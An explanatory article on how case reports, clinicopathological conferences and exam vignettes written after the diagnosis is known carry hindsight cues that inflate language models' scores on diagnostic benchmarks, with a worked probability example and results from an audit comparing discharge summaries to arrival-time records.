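# How case reports written after the diagnosis is known affect tests of AI diagnosis

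## What is a hindsight-written case, and why are AI systems tested on them?

Researchers usually test whether an AI system can diagnose illness by giving it a written description of a patient and asking what the patient has. The system is now most often a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers in ordinary prose. The description tends to come from a medical journal, a teaching conference, an examination or a hospital discharge summary, and its author nearly always wrote it already knowing the diagnosis. A doctor who saw the same patient on the first day had to work out which complaints mattered and which tests to order without knowing the diagnosis.

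A hindsight-written case is a description of a patient that someone wrote after learning the diagnosis. The general name for any such account is "retrospective text." The confirmed diagnosis is the one that a biopsy, an autopsy, a decisive test or the course of the illness eventually established, and testers use it as the right answer. An author who knows that answer may unintentionally write a description that leads to it. A model could then score well on written cases and do much worse with a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

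### One patient, six documents

In an invented example, a 61-year-old man with type 2 diabetes comes to an emergency department because his legs have grown weak and he has fallen twice. A triage nurse spends a few minutes with him and records his chief complaint ("leg weakness, falls"), vital signs, a pain score and a grade of urgency. The nurse has to decide how soon a doctor must see him, but doesn't yet need to know what is causing the weakness.

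Some hours later a doctor questions and examines him and writes the admission note. In the United States, hospitals must have a history and physical examination in the record within 24 hours of admission (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), completed by a physician, an oromaxillofacial surgeon or another qualified licensed person (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). The doctor learns that the man's feet have been numb for about a year, and she finds swollen ankles and no ankle reflexes. She reasonably records diabetic neuropathy, nerve damage from long-standing high blood sugar, as the likely cause. The federal rules list "admitting diagnosis" and "final diagnosis" as separate entries in the record, and in this man's case the two will differ. The triage record and the admission note contain presentation-time information, meaning what staff knew or recorded when he arrived, before anyone had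 made the diagnosis.

Over the next ten days the diabetic explanation proves wrong. Nerve tests show damage to the insulating sheath of the nerves, a blood test finds an abnormal protein produced by a single clone of cells, and a biopsy of a dense spot in the pelvis finds those cells. The man has POEMS syndrome, a rare disorder in which abnormal plasma cells damage the nerves and also affect other organs, the hormones and the skin. A doctor who now knows what to look for goes back to the bedside and notices that the man's skin has darkened. His wife, whom nobody had asked about it before, says it began last winter.

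When he leaves, the clinician responsible for the stay writes the discharge summary. Banner Health, a US hospital operator, allows seven days after discharge for this, and federal rules allow 30 days to complete the record with its final diagnosis. The summary opens with a history of the illness, which a reader could easily mistake for what the man told staff on arrival. It now describes a year of progressive numbness, with ankle swelling and darkening of the skin. The diabetes has moved down to the list of past conditions.

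Some months later, two of his doctors publish a case report, a journal article that describes one patient. One real case report, *POEMS syndrome mimicking diabetic peripheral neuropathy*, gives the diagnosis in its title. Its timeline has a column for the "clinical significance" of each event. The entry for the dizziness and fatigue a year before admission is "Initially considered diabetic peripheral neuropathy", and a reader can tell from "initially" that the diagnosis later changed.

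The hospital might also present him at a clinicopathological conference (CPC), a teaching exercise in which an expert reasons aloud about a written case before learning the confirmed diagnosis. Walter Cannon and Richard Cabot started the format at Harvard Medical School at the start of the twentieth century, according to *Clinico-pathological correlation*. The best-known series comes from Massachusetts General Hospital and appears in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). In the published cases, as *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* describes them, one physician presents the first part of the history and others who were involved add scans and later findings. The expert has only the history and preliminary test results, and *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) characterises the articles as lightly edited transcripts,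 organised as puzzles that end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. The people who select and prepare the case already know that diagnosis. They may also select it for its teaching value. At the weekly conference in *Does a learner-centered approach using teleconference improve medical students' psychological safety*, for example, department staff choose the case for what it teaches about clinical reasoning, and a doctor in the third or fourth year of postgraduate training usually prepares it.

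The last type is the vignette, a short written case made for teaching or testing. Its author starts from the answer and may not have a real patient in mind. The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) in the United States instructs authors to write questions that can be answered without seeing the answer options, and recommends covering the options to check. One of its examples is a 32-year-old man with four days of progressive weakness, a respiratory infection ten days before, intact sensation and no reflexes. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, an immune attack on the nerves that often follows an infection. The vignette doesn't mention unrelated problems, such as an old back injury or a rash. Researchers write vignettes for AI tests in much the same way. For *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language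 models* (2026), physicians prepared 180 vignettes in French, drawing on medical guidelines, textbooks and courses, or details of real encounters. For each vignette, they also wrote out the reasoning that leads to the final diagnosis.

| Document | When the author writes it | Author | Does the author know the confirmed diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage record | Minutes after arrival | Triage nurse | No |
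| Admission note | Within about a day | Admitting clinician | No, but has a working guess |
| Discharge summary | At discharge or some days later | Clinician responsible for the stay | Usually |
| Case report | Often months later | Usually the treating doctors | Yes |
| CPC | After the pathology result | Hospital staff | Yes, though the invited expert does not |
| Exam vignette | At any time | Teacher or examiner | Yes, and starts from it |

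### Why test builders use them

Developers have tested diagnostic programs on published case series for half a century. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes the NEJM conferences, which date from 1923, as the long-standing gold standard for these tests. A benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers, is of little use once every system gets nearly everything right, so developers use cases that puzzled a hospital team, which leave room for systems to differ. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 NEJM cases into an interactive test, with diagnoses ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a biologically active tumour.

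Availability matters at least as much. Hospital records are private, and researchers who use MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified records from one US centre, must hold credentials and sign a data use agreement that may restrict where they can run a model. Case reports are already in print and often free to reuse. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with 98,994 open-access reports and produced 14,489 test and training cases from more than 800 journals. The NEJM conferences are a partial exception, since researchers need a licence to use them and cannot pass the texts on. Reports also commonly give the history, the examination, the test results and a discussion of alternative diagnoses, so test builders can mark a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

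Case reports also come with a confirmed diagnosis, which testers need to mark an AI system's answers. Wu and colleagues excluded reports that did not state one. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, cut 392 reports off before the authors' assessment and used each report's own final diagnosis as the gold standard. A triage record has no confirmed diagnosis attached, but testers could take the question from that record and the answer from the discharge summary. Taking both from the same late document is convenient, but it brings in text that its author shaped around the answer. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge as much about the NEJM conferences, which they call "highly curated and information dense" and better suited to showing an ideal of expert reasoning than real diagnosis.

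### What counts as a hindsight cue

A hindsight cue is a feature of a text that points to the diagnosis and is there because the author knew the diagnosis. The darkened skin in the invented patient's discharge summary is one example. It suggests POEMS syndrome, and it was recorded only because a doctor who had seen the biopsy went looking for it. The way an author presents a case can also create cues. The author may put the telling symptom in the first sentence, choose the textbook phrase over the patient's own words, or leave out the sore shoulder that took up half the first conversation. An author can do this without being dishonest, and every sentence may be true. A rough check is to ask whether the feature would still be there if the same author had described the same patient without knowing the diagnosis.

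Contamination is a separate problem in which a test case or its answer was in the model's training data, so the model may recall the case instead of solving it. *DiagnosisArena* (2025), a benchmark of diagnostic reasoning, raises this concern because training data often include journal articles. Developers can guard against contamination by testing on cases published after the model's training ended, but this does not remove the hindsight cues in those cases. Conversely, a model that had memorised a triage record and its outcome would benefit from contamination even if the record contained no hindsight cues.

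Journals also prefer unusual patients. Wu and colleagues note that authors typically write case reports to highlight a rare or complex disease. Buckley and colleagues find that the NEJM conferences also favour such diseases, along with unusual presentations of common ones. This preference affects which patients are included in a test, while hindsight cues affect how authors describe those patients. The preference could still help a model that recognised the style of a case report and guessed a rare disease, but it could hurt one that reasonably favoured common diseases.

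Some case reports also state the answer in the text. If a case reads "findings typical of POEMS syndrome", the model has nothing left to diagnose, so test builders use a leakage filter, a step that rejects or edits cases whose text states the answer. Such a filter would not remove the darkened skin. It can also flag legitimate text, such as a mention of a chronic illness that doctors diagnosed years ago and that belongs in the patient's history.

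The hardest distinction to make is between hindsight cues and findings that help a doctor reach the diagnosis at the bedside. The missing reflexes in the Guillain-Barré vignette point strongly to the diagnosis, but any careful examiner would record them, so a model that uses them is reasoning legitimately. A hindsight cue is included because the writer already knows the diagnosis, and a report seldom shows why a finding was included. The sentence about the man's skin in the discharge summary would have been ordinary history-taking if the admitting doctor had asked about it on the first evening.

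### Measuring accuracy, and the difference between two texts

A model under test usually returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis comes first, and top-k accuracy is the share in which it appears anywhere in the first k entries. A case with the right diagnosis in third place therefore counts as correct for top-5 accuracy but not for top-1.

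Two scores with the same label may measure different things, because testers differ on what counts as right. Hirosawa and colleagues used marks from physicians who accepted an answer if it matched the diagnosis with acceptable specificity, or was close enough for the patient to receive appropriate treatment safely. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, an audit of emergency admissions, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had models rank 50 fixed categories of disease, where blind guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Scores from the two designs cannot be compared directly.

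Comparing results within one study design avoids that problem. The measure used throughout is accuracy on the retrospective text minus accuracy on presentation-time information, for the same patients and the same model. Suppose a model ranks the right diagnosis first for 50 of 100 patients when it reads their discharge summaries, but for 30 when it reads what staff recorded on arrival. The difference is 20 percentage points. Because the patients are the same, the selection of rare diseases cannot by itself produce the gap. The gap can still come from contamination, if the model was trained on the published account but not the triage record, or from later text that states the diagnosis.

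Even without those two, the difference in scores measures more than hindsight. For the invented patient, the discharge summary gives a model far more information than "leg weakness, falls", and the extra information is of several kinds. The admitting doctor learned about the year of numb feet by asking. The nerve test came later, so nobody could have known its result on arrival, however good their questions. The darkened skin is hindsight. Each may raise the score, and subtracting one score from the other gives only their combined effect.

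Zhu and colleagues faced this obstacle because MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency physicians wrote at the time. They reconstructed what was known at presentation from sex, the triage record and the discharge summary's sections on earlier illnesses, family history and allergies. This leaves out the history of the present illness, which a clinician gets in the first few minutes by asking, so they call the difference they measured an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. The bound is not quite strict, because whoever wrote the borrowed sections knew the outcome, and any hindsight in them would raise the presentation-time score and shrink the difference. The missing history probably has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

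They conclude that only admission notes written at the time could show how much of the gap is due to hindsight. Those notes would supply the missing history, but they have their own bias. The doctor who admitted the invented patient suspected diabetes, so she asked questions based on that suspicion and recorded the answers. A model that reads her note may reach the same wrong diagnosis.

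## How does knowing the diagnosis change what physicians judge and write?

For half a century, psychologists have studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was easier to predict than it really was. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 scholarly papers on it. The medical experiments concern what physicians judge, but a benchmark built from case reports depends on what they write.

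### What the experiments measured

In *The Consequences of the Hindsight Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Arkes (2013) credits the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff with the first systematic study of the bias, in 1975. Fischhoff gave several groups the same account of a historical conflict. He told one group nothing about how it ended and told each of the others a different ending. He then asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been, given the account. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told. Knowing the ending also changed which facts they considered relevant, and they were largely unaware of its influence. Roese and Vohs describe a stricter version in which people who know the outcome must answer as if they didn't. They still tend to give that outcome a higher probability than people who don't know it.

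Hal Arkes and colleagues used the design with physicians in 1981. One group read a case history and gave a probability to each of four possible diagnoses. Four other groups read the same history, but the researchers told each group that a different diagnosis was correct and asked what probabilities they would have given before knowing it. When the researchers named a diagnosis that the first group had thought unlikely, physicians claimed they would have given it a far higher probability than the first group did. The case history can't explain this difference, because it was the same for every group.

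A CPC allows much the same test on a real case, because the audience hears the case before the pathologist announces the diagnosis. Hospitals pick difficult cases, according to Arkes, so the physician who presents one is often wrong. In *Hindsight Bias* (1988), Dawson, Arkes and colleagues questioned 160 physicians and trainees at four of these conferences. Half the audience estimated the probability of each of five diagnoses before the announcement. After it, the other half gave the probabilities they thought they would have given beforehand. In the first group, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first, while 50% of the second group believed they would have done so.

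With about 80 people in each half, the true difference could plausibly be from 5 to 35 percentage points. Less experienced physicians showed the bias on both easy and difficult cases, while more experienced ones showed it only on the easier cases. Perhaps the experienced physicians could still remember how unsure they had been about the difficult cases, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

Anyone who prepares a case for publication already knows the diagnosis, like the second half of that audience. Judging by Dawson's figures, an author who wants to set a fair puzzle would tend to underestimate how hard the case is for someone who has read only the first page. This could help, since an author who thinks the answer is obvious might cut some of the clues. But the author could equally regard a clue as a routine finding that any doctor would have recorded.

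The same difficulty affects physicians who review possible diagnostic errors. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) discusses a 48-year-old woman with abdominal pain whose doctor noted a blocked bowel as a possibility and sent her home to try a constipation medicine first. She came back the next day and a scan showed the blockage. Whether the doctor made a mistake depends on how likely a blockage looked on the first day, and reviewers who know about the scan will tend to overestimate that likelihood.

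Hindsight bias is usually modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and giving a higher estimate, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. The effect varied with how familiar people were with the task and what kind of outcome information they received, and almanac-type general-knowledge questions could make it unusually large. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the conditions.

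A small correlation can still matter for a test score. The 20-point gap at the CPCs is a correlation of about .20 on the same scale, only a little above the average. More recent work suggests the result depends on what the experimenter asks. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reproduced the effect both when comparing people's own earlier and later estimates and when comparing estimates from separate groups. But *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found it only in people's memory of what they had expected. Their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable the outcome had been fell once they knew it.

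### From judging to writing

These experiments measure probability estimates, and none of them tests writing. A physician could overestimate how predictable a diagnosis was and still write a neutral account of the patient. But knowing the diagnosis could plausibly affect the account too, because knowing an outcome affects memory. Roese and Vohs describe how a known outcome strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive. In one experiment they cite, people read about a date, and some of them learned that it had ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details of the evening in ways that fitted the ending, while the rest remembered a more typical date. A doctor who writes a case report months after the biopsy, from memory and a thick file, could easily do something similar.

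Storytelling probably adds to this. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when a story is more coherent, because a narrative makes its events look connected and inevitable. Case reports are short narratives, and good editors ask for the narrative to be made clearer.

Psychologists have documented hindsight bias in other kinds of writing, such as Wikipedia articles. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that asks language models to find triggers of bias in news stories, lists signs of hindsight bias in a text. Some are blatant and would rarely appear in a case report, such as the phrase "anyone could have seen this coming". Another sign, closer to medical writing, is that the author cites the early warnings that proved right and ignores how uncertain things looked at the time.

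Researchers could test whether knowing the diagnosis changes what physicians write by giving them the same complete patient file, telling half of them the confirmed diagnosis, and asking everyone to write up the first day. They could then compare which findings each half mentioned, and check whether new readers found the diagnosis more easily from one set of texts. A stronger version would use a patient whose findings fit two diseases and tell different writers different diagnoses, as Arkes and colleagues did with their case history. No published study seems to have done either, so the claim that physicians write hindsight into case reports rests on experiments about judgement and memory, and on signs in the finished texts.

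Medical teachers have tried to deal with the problem by withholding the diagnosis from those working through the case. Waliany, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach*, describe an optional course at Stanford in which neither the students nor the physician teaching them knew the diagnosis. A facilitator revealed a real patient's record visit by visit, in the order in which the treating doctors had seen it, and the physician reasoned aloud about each part. The course ran to 27 one-hour sessions between 2015 and 2018, and 170 of 750 eligible students took it. The organisers invited 15 physicians to lead a discussion, and 12 agreed. One of the three who declined was reluctant to lead without seeing the case first.

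The evidence that the course helped students is thin. In 2016, 29 participants and 35 other students rated their own skills on 14 items before and after the course. First-year participants' ratings improved more than the comparison group's on three items, and second-years' on one. Both years reported a better grasp of how clinicians reason step by step towards a diagnosis. With 28 comparisons, one or two would cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, and all four results were close to it. Nobody tested whether the students had become better at diagnosis.

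One of the physicians who ran the course compiled each case from the patient's full electronic record, and two colleagues edited it. They kept the original order of events, but they chose which data were relevant, and they could see how the case ended. The course hid the diagnosis only from the teacher and the students. An AI benchmark that cuts off a case report before its final paragraph likewise hides the diagnosis from the AI but not from the person who wrote the report.

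### How a text can point to its answer

The author's most basic choice is which findings to include. A woman with a long-standing cough may mention a sore knee, poor sleep, a new job and the budgerigars she keeps. An author who knows that she has bird fancier's lung, an allergic reaction to feathers and droppings, will include the budgerigars and leave out the sore knee. One well-chosen finding can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. When *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) added the top finding in its "Hindsight" ranking near the start of 33 cases, 48.5% of the diagnoses were right, compared with 3.0% when it added a control finding, although the control findings were not equally informative.

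Authors have even more choice over which normal results to report, because every patient has so many. A man with weak thighs might have forty blood results on file, nearly all of them normal. If the report gives only his normal creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle, it steers the reader away from muscle disease and towards nerve disease. The result is true, and a careful doctor might well have noted it on the first day, but would probably have noted a dozen others too.

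The order of facts in a report can also point readers toward the diagnosis, even when nothing is added or removed. Suppose a woman complains of a cough and fever, and only in a third conversation remembers that she swam in Lake Malawi two months ago. A report that begins "A 34-year-old woman who had recently returned from Malawi" puts the decisive fact first, and a reader will think of schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection caught from fresh water, before reading about the cough. Order can affect a model's answers too. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports an experiment by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier in which GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when a vignette opened with coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it opened with the patient's chronic lung disease.

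Emphasis that hints at the diagnosis is harder to identify. A report on an anaemic man might cover his kidney function in half a line, but describe the tiny red spots on his lips in two sentences and include a photograph. The spots suggest hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia, an inherited disorder of fragile blood vessels. A text-only model doesn't receive the photograph, but it still receives the two sentences.

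Patients also rarely describe their symptoms in textbook terms. A man who said that his chest "hurt like hell, right through" may appear in the published report with "tearing chest pain radiating to the back", the standard description of a split in the wall of the aorta. Zhu and colleagues found words that hinted at the diagnosis in the case summaries they audited. A simple classifier based on word frequencies gave heavy weight to "melena" (black, tarry stools) for bleeding in the gut and to "flatus" (intestinal gas) for a blocked intestine. A leakage filter that searches for diagnosis names would leave both words in place. However, some patients may well have reported these details on arrival.

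Some cues come from what other doctors did. If a report says that a woman's drooping eyelids lifted after a dose of pyridostigmine, a reader who knows the drug will think of myasthenia gravis, the muscle-weakening disease it treats. Zhu and colleagues found that between 42% and 47% of the discharge-summary histories they examined listed a procedure that staff had performed. They also cite an audit in which language models inferred rare diseases from treatments in the text.

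Mentioning a rare test has much the same effect, even without its result. Doctors rarely measure ceruloplasmin, a copper-carrying protein in the blood, unless they suspect Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the liver and brain. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues more generally that the tests, consultations and monitoring in hospital records reflect clinicians' existing judgement, so a model may predict well without noticing anything that the staff had missed. A test ordered on the second day reflects what the doctor suspected at the time, and it would appear in an honest record of that day. Hindsight affects the case report when its author includes the ceruloplasmin test but leaves out eight others that led nowhere.

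A reader can also draw clues about the diagnosis from the fact that a case was published. Migraine is a sensible first guess for a 30-year-old who comes to a clinic with headaches and blurred vision, but a poor guess for the same patient in a journal, because an editor would be unlikely to publish an ordinary migraine. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (Noroozizadeh and Weiss, 2025), which builds a research dataset from case reports, lists publication bias and the over-representation of rare findings among the weaknesses of such collections. This preference for unusual patients can reinforce the cues that hindsight leaves in a report.

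### How a worthless finding becomes evidence

A hypothetical calculation shows how much an author's choice of findings could matter. Suppose a patient has either diagnosis A or diagnosis B, and B is nine times as common, so the prior odds of A are 1:9, or a probability of 10%. Suppose also that mild itching occurs in 30% of patients with each disease. A doctor who learns at the bedside that the patient itches should still think A has a probability of 10%, because itching is equally common in both diseases.

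Suppose authors who know the diagnosis then write up the cases. Itching is part of the standard description of A but not of B, so when a patient has itching, they mention it 90% of the time if the diagnosis is A but only 15% of the time if it is B.

| | Patient has A | Patient has B |
|---|---|---|
| Itching is present | 30% | 30% |
| Author mentions it, if present | 90% | 15% |
| Itching appears in the report | 27% | 4.5% |

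The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a piece of evidence appears with one diagnosis as with the other. It is 0.30/0.30 = 1 for the itching itself and 0.27/0.045 = 6 for the mention of itching. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, which for the mention are 1/9 × 6 = 2/3. The mention therefore raises the reader's probability from 10% to 40%, although the itching itself would not change a bedside doctor's estimate.

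The absence of itching from a report is also informative, though less so than a mention. Itching is missing from 73% of reports on A and 95.5% of reports on B, so its absence lowers the probability of A from 10% to about 8%. Mentions of two findings, each as informative as itching, would raise the probability from 10% to 80% if authors chose them independently. If journals published A as often as B, the reader would start at 50%, and a single mention would raise the probability to 86%.

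This result depends on authors mentioning itching at different rates for the two diseases when patients have it. If a doctor didn't know the diagnosis and recorded itching half the time whatever the cause, the ratio would be 0.15/0.15 = 1, and a mention of itching would be as useless as the symptom itself for telling the diseases apart. The 90% and 15% are made up, and real mention rates might be much closer together. Measuring them would require the patients' full records as well as the published reports, since a report doesn't list what its author left out.

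A human expert may use this kind of evidence consciously, by asking why the author mentioned the itching. A language model can use it without reasoning about the author. If its training data contain thousands of reports in which itching goes with A, it can learn the association and apply it to the next report. This looks like medical knowledge on a benchmark of case reports, but the same association would mislead the model about a patient who happens to itch.

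### Testing whether case reports foreshadow their diagnoses

If authors do shape their case reports to fit the known diagnosis, that diagnosis should be a fairly predictable continuation of the preceding text. Hirosawa and colleagues measured something close to this with their 392 truncated case reports. They wanted a score that could help sort good suggestions from bad ones in a model's differential diagnosis, and were not looking for hindsight cues.

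Their measure was conditional perplexity. A language model reads the truncated case, followed by the words "The final diagnosis is". It then assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of a candidate diagnosis, given everything before it. For a diagnosis d of N tokens x₁ to x_N after a case description c, the score is

PPL(d | c) = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A diagnosis of two tokens with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/40 has a perplexity of 20, the same as if each token had been one of 20 equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the diagnosis was easier to predict.

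The candidates came from lists of up to ten diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced for the same reports in 2023. Physicians had judged 823 of the suggestions correct and 10,875 incorrect. A separate small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored the diagnoses. The median perplexity was 39.9 for the confirmed diagnoses, 43.3 for the correct suggestions and 133.3 for the incorrect ones.

The perplexity scores of correct and incorrect suggestions overlapped a good deal. A randomly chosen correct suggestion had lower perplexity than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two times in three (an area under the curve of 0.666, where 0.5 is chance). Within a single list, the correct diagnosis had lower perplexity than the average of the wrong ones in 88% to 91% of cases, but a few very improbable suggestions can inflate that average. It had lower perplexity than the most predictable wrong diagnosis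 in only about a quarter of the lists. One might expect this model to do better if the reports contained many clues to the diagnosis, but it is very small and might miss cues that a larger model would use.

Simple repetition of words explains only part of the result. The share of a diagnosis's words that also appeared in the case description distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses less well than perplexity did (0.570), and checking for the exact phrase did not help (0.500). The link between perplexity and correctness also held after Hirosawa and colleagues adjusted for the length of the diagnosis, how common its words were among the candidates, and the length of the case. They acknowledge that the reports may contain wording that hints at the diagnosis.

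Correct diagnoses should be more predictable even without foreshadowing. A patient with pneumonia has a cough, a fever and a shadow on the X-ray, and any competent account of those findings makes "pneumonia" a likely next word, whether or not its author knew the diagnosis. The study can't separate this explanation from foreshadowing. Contamination could also explain the result, since the scoring model may have seen some of the reports in training.

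Hirosawa and colleagues suggest scoring each diagnosis against another patient's case description as a control. That would show how much of the score comes from familiar disease names, which are easy to predict after any text. It wouldn't show whether hindsight affected the report, because a mismatched description removes the patient's real findings along with the author's cues. A better test would be to score the same diagnosis after the patient's admission note and again after the published report, with the same findings available in both. If the confirmed diagnosis were more predictable after the report, the likely reason would be how the author selected or presented those findings.

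### When the writer is a language model

Language models, as well as physicians, now write test cases. Benchmark builders often have a model turn a discharge summary or case report into a shorter vignette, and the model usually reads the whole document first. Hindsight may therefore affect the cases that models write, too. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura and colleagues, 2026) examines how exposure to future data affects a language model's clinical judgement. Zhu and colleagues distinguish that work from their own audit of benchmarks.

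Petrova reports an experiment in which Wang and Redelmeier had GPT-4, now an old model, answer as 500 different imaginary clinicians. They showed it two versions of a vignette with the same clinical facts but different outcomes. GPT-4 called the treatment inappropriate in 85% of responses when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. The effect was much larger than the average in the human studies, but the two measures are not comparable, and judging a treatment by its result is a different task from estimating how likely a diagnosis had seemed before it was known. They also tested Gemini-1.0-Pro, which showed a different pattern of biases, so one model's susceptibility doesn't reliably predict another's.

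There is more direct evidence on what models write. Zhu and colleagues used an existing benchmark's instructions to have a model summarise patients' histories up to their arrival at hospital. Their leakage filter rejected 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis. Of those that passed, 46.9% still contained a word associated with the diagnosis, in some cases probably because the patient had a known chronic illness.

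Rewriting can add diagnosis terms even when the model wasn't given the later history. To check the effect of format, Zhu and colleagues had the same model turn their reconstructed presentation-time records into prose. The number of records containing a diagnosis term rose from 450 to 531 out of 1,635. The model was given neither an account of the present illness nor the final diagnosis, so the extra terms were presumably guesses or spelled-out versions of nurses' abbreviations.

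## How much easier is diagnosis from a retrospective text than from what was known on arrival?

Zhu and colleagues gave language models several descriptions of the same emergency patients, including two drawn from the discharge summary and two containing roughly what staff could have known on arrival. On average, the models ranked the right diagnosis first for about 40% of patients when they read a benchmark-style summary and about 25% when they read the arrival information. The comparison is part of an audit called HINDAUDIT, which found much less hindsight in the test results that some benchmarks simulate.

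### Four descriptions of each patient

Zhu and colleagues started with 264,058 emergency or urgent admissions in MIMIC-IV whose discharge summaries had a history, a physical examination and a diagnosis. They left out injuries and mental disorders. They also left out transfers and patients admitted after a procedure, because doctors have often diagnosed these patients before they arrive. They then kept one admission per patient and the 50 most common groups of diagnoses, such as heart failure or intestinal obstruction, with at most 600 cases in each. They used a small language model to help remove cases whose diagnosis seemed to predate the admission.

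This left 27,489 admissions, about a tenth of which formed the test set. The main comparison covers the 1,053 test cases with both a triage record and a summary that passed the leakage filter. Each case came in four versions.

The benchmark-style summary uses the method of DiagGym, a virtual hospital for training diagnostic agents (programs that order tests before they give a diagnosis). A language model reads the patient's record and summarises the patient's state before arrival, with instructions to leave out tests, treatments and anything that happened in hospital. The discharge history is the original text of the discharge summary up to the physical examination. The presentation-time reconstruction combines the triage record with the sections on allergies, earlier illnesses and family history. The shortest version gives only the patient's sex and chief complaint.

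Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented patient. The arrival record of a 68-year-old woman lists a complaint of weakness, a fast pulse, slightly low blood pressure and a history of hypertension and osteoarthritis. In the summary of the same admission, she has had black, tarry stools for two days, feels lightheaded when she stands and takes ibuprofen every day for her knee. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, so most doctors would think of gastrointestinal bleeding at once, although the summary never names it.

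### The difference in accuracy

The main comparison tested three versions of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and Phi-4, with 14 billion. Each model read one version of a case and a list of the 50 groups, then ranked the five most likely groups. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right group came first.

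| | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history | Presentation-time reconstruction | Sex and chief complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.5 | 42.8 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.3 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.0 | 46.0 | 27.5 | 25.8 |
| Phi-4 | 41.9 | 47.2 | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| Mean of these four | 39.7 | 45.3 | 25.4 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (added later) | 34.4 | 39.8 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
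| Mean of the four, replication | 36.2 | 43.1 | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| Word-based classifier | 48.1 | 55.1 | 33.1 | 35.0 |

The four models' mean accuracy was 14.2 percentage points higher with the summary than with the reconstruction (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 16.5), and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history (17.5 to 22.2). For 1,053 patients, these gains equal about 150 more correct diagnoses with the summary and 210 more with the discharge history. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different developer, had the lowest scores and the largest gaps.

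The models did better with the summary than with the reconstruction in 82% of the 49 groups with at least ten cases. The summary helped most with intestinal obstruction (48 points), abdominal hernia (45), strokes caused by a blocked artery (34), heart failure (32) and gastrointestinal bleeding (27). These figures are rough, because each group had only 10 to 31 cases. The models did slightly worse with the summary for nausea and vomiting, headache and unexplained chest pain. In those groups the chief complaint is already the diagnosis, so a longer text can only distract the models.

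Zhu and colleagues had not set out to measure this gap. They wrote down a hypothesis and a pass mark before each of their planned tests, and the first six tests all failed. Five of them concerned simulated results. The sixth compared two word-based classifiers, one trained on summaries and one on chief complaints, by the average probability that each gave to the right group. The averages were almost equal, even though the summary classifier was right for 49.1% of patients and the chief-complaint classifier for only 35.7%. The summary classifier was badly underconfident. It gave its top diagnosis an average probability of about 25% but was right about half the time. Zhu and colleagues still reported the test as failed, as their rule required.

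They found the gap in the language models' accuracy afterwards, in an exploratory analysis. Because trying enough analyses will eventually produce an impressive result by chance, they registered a replication before running it. They used the same models, prompt and kinds of text on 1,091 other patients, whom they had not yet asked any language model to diagnose. They would count the replication as a success only if both gaps were statistically distinguishable from zero and at least 5 points wide. The summary's advantage was 11.1 points (8.9 to 13.2) and the discharge history's was 18.1 (15.8 to 20.3).

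Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The replication is weaker evidence against a flaw in the design, because the new patients came from the same hospital and the researchers prepared the texts in the same way. The researchers also recorded their plan in an internal, timestamped protocol rather than registering it publicly beforehand.

### Other explanations for the gap

Language models might do better on the summaries because they are fluent prose, whereas triage records are terse lists. To check, Zhu and colleagues had the model that wrote the summaries rewrite the reconstructions with the same instructions. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, averaged over five models, and the summaries still led by 13.2 points. The rewriting also added some diagnosis terms, which if anything made the reconstructions slightly easier to diagnose. The check controls for style but not length, since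 the rewritten records contained less information than the summaries.

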